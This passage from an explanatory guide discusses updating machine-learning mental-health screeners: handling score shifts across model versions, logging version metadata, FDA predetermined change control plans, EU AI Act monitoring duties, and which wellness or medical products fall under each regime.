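Besides demographic groups, a service could compare phone types, and shift workers with everybody else. Zhang interviewed 14 researchers in the field, and several worried that studies limited to iPhones leave out people with Android phones. One suggested that it may be easier to draw insights from people with regular routines. Zhang also found no plan for regularly updating data or models in any of the papers behind the eight algorithms, so nobody had planned to repeat such checks after release.

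### When a person's score jumps

Suppose a student's weekly score has stayed near 0.42 for three months, below the threshold of 0.5. The service installs a new version, which gives 0.55 for the same week of data. A counsellor who sees only the chart would think her condition had suddenly worsened.

Showing staff both the old and new versions' scores during an overlap period prevents them from mistaking a change in the model for a change in the person. If someone's score rises after the update but the old version still gives her earlier score of 0.43, she has not changed. Each score draws on 28 days of data, so the overlap should last about eight weeks to include two separate windows. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 0.13, from everyone's new score would not work, because the new version raises some people's scores and lowers others'.

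Engineers can also run the new version on her stored data, if the service kept the raw data or the features that version needs. If it gives about 0.55 for every week of the past year, the chart becomes flat again. The recomputed scores will look more accurate than they should if her past answers were in the new training data. The service should keep the original scores alongside the new ones, because counsellors acted on the originals.

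Software should record the versions of the model, threshold, feature program, device firmware and questionnaire with every score. Analysts can then tell a change of model from a change of watch, and alerts based on score changes can ignore jumps that coincide with a release. The FDA asks device makers how they will show users the version behind a result, whether they will rerun past data, and whether they will tell patients if the difference matters clinically.

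### US rules on planned updates

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs fresh authorisation for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes this step for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. Congress explicitly authorised the agency to accept such plans in 2022, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three parts as the 2024 version:

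- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. Under the 2024 text, a maker who departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal. If a version misses the plan's acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and cannot release that version. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a hospital monitor may reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The 690-label comparison is the same kind of test.

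A depression screener's plan could cover retraining on newer labels from the same population, or support for new watches that meet a stated specification. Two other FDA examples describe changes that such a plan would not cover. In one, a maker needed a new application because it used a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so a screener that switched to another questionnaire for its true labels could also need one. In the other, a maker needed a new application to give patients a tool authorised for their doctors.

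Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise its wider January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published shared principles for such plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under these principles, changes must stay within the device's original purpose. The principles also distinguish changes for all users from changes for a single hospital or patient, and some countries may not allow the second kind. A maker of personal models would have to check the rules in each country, and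 some regulators do not accept change plans at all.

### EU rules on monitoring after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider must have a documented plan for monitoring the system, and must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. For medical devices, providers report most such incidents under device law instead. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

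The Act has its own version of the change plan. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new one. The Act sets no minimum number of labels, so providers must justify the number they use.

The 2024 text of the Act applied the high-risk duties from August 2026 for uses it lists, such as emotion recognition, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates and changes to how the Act treats medical devices. Developers should therefore take the dates from the current consolidated text.

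### Which products the rules cover

In both the US and the EU, how a product is regulated depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. US law defines a medical device partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. EU law treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, which includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It also lists emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, whether or not the product is medical.

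| Product | US device rules | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screener that flags possible depression for a clinician | Yes | Yes |
| Watch app that shows steps and sleep to encourage healthy habits | No | No |
| Wellness app that infers sadness or anxiety from heart rate | Usually not, if it makes no claim about a disease | Probably, as emotion recognition |
| Home system that logs activities for a resident | Only if its purpose is to detect or manage an illness | Only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

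It is unclear whether location and phone-unlocking times count as biometric data, and so whether a mood app that uses only those falls under emotion recognition. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. A university that used wristband data to find students who need counselling would have to show that its purpose was medical, and would then probably have to meet the rules for medical devices.
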